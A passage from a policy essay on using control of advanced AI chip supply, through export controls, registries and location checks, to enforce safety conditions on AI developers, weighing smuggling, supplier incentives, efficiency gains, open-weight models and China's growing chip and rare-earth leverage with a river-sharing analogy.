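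Export controls also don't cover domestic sales, so an American developer needs no export licence to install Nvidia's chips in Texas. Congress would have to pass a new law to make domestic supply depend on safety. A Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting chips in a foreign data centre. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to this kind of remote access. Members of Congress had also proposed making location checks compulsory.

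Chips are easier to smuggle when the controller cannot track where they go. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many would be enough for several training runs above the American threshold. The estimate's wide range is a reason to keep a registry.

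### Gatekeepers with a share in the sales

Nobody in the chip supply chain earns money by refusing customers. A supplier that withholds 100,000 chips priced at $30,000 each gives up $3 billion in sales unless another customer buys them. While chips are scarce, another customer will, so refusing one careless developer may cost the supplier very little. Imposing the condition would cost suppliers least during a shortage, and they would face the most pressure to drop it when sales slowed.

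The American government now has a similar interest. In December 2025 President Trump announced that it would take 25 per cent of the revenue from sales of H200 chips to China. Officials who decide whether a sale is safe should not depend on the income from it. The judges in Mula had water to sell, but they did not receive a bonus each time they let someone open a gate.

Using control over chips for national rivalry also makes it harder to use that control for safety. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold to China contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. A Chinese buyer has good reason to fear that an American location check could later be used to shut its chips down, so a safety agreement would need to limit the check to information both governments had agreed to share. No agreement specifies what a developer must do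 to keep its chips, whereas a treaty set how much water Mexico owed when the United States linked tariffs to its overdue deliveries in 2025.

### More capable models from fewer chips

A limit on chips weakens as developers learn to use them better. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace held, a model that took 32,000 chips to train would take 4,000 two years later. The registry would have to track ever smaller batches of chips, until it covered companies and universities that pose no special danger.

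This objection is strongest against using chip controls to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands permanently. It matters less for the most advanced models, because the leading developers use the same improvements and still want as many chips as they can get. Controls could therefore slow progress on the most advanced models but fail to contain abilities that were at the frontier two years earlier.

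Open-weight models make containment harder still, because anyone can download them and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese open-weight models. A supplier that withholds chips for the next model still cannot recall copies of the last one, so any safety condition would have to apply before release.

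### When the downstream user digs a well

China's own chip industry is the most serious limit on control from upstream. The two-user river shows how quickly the upstream user's advantage can disappear. Suppose B finds its own source of *w* units below A. The most that the two can gain by sharing A's water, compared with each acting alone, is then

(10 − *w*)² / 4.

| Water from B's own source | Gain from a deal with A |
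|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 |

B can weaken A's position by replacing only some of A's water. Having four units of its own, less than half of what it could use, removes 64 per cent of the value of a deal. The first units matter most because B would use them for its most urgent needs.

China is still short of compute. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests American chips would still be very valuable to a Chinese developer.

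The gap is smaller for running models than for training them. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. Export controls have given China a strong reason to finish it. A threat to withhold chips therefore weakens over time and with each use.

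On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

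China is also upstream in raw materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which chip factories and lithography machines need. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to use Chinese rare earths in making advanced chips. It suspended the rule the next month as part of a truce with the United States. Each country can therefore damage the other's AI industry, much as Mexico and the United States are each upstream on a different river.

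That balance gives both governments a reason to negotiate, but it also ties chip supply to every other trade dispute between them. A developer that had kept all its safety promises could lose its chip supply in a dispute over tariffs, and would then have no reason to keep those promises. To prevent this, the two governments would have to promise to continue deliveries to compliant developers during trade disputes, and let a joint body, instead of either trade ministry, decide which developers were compliant.
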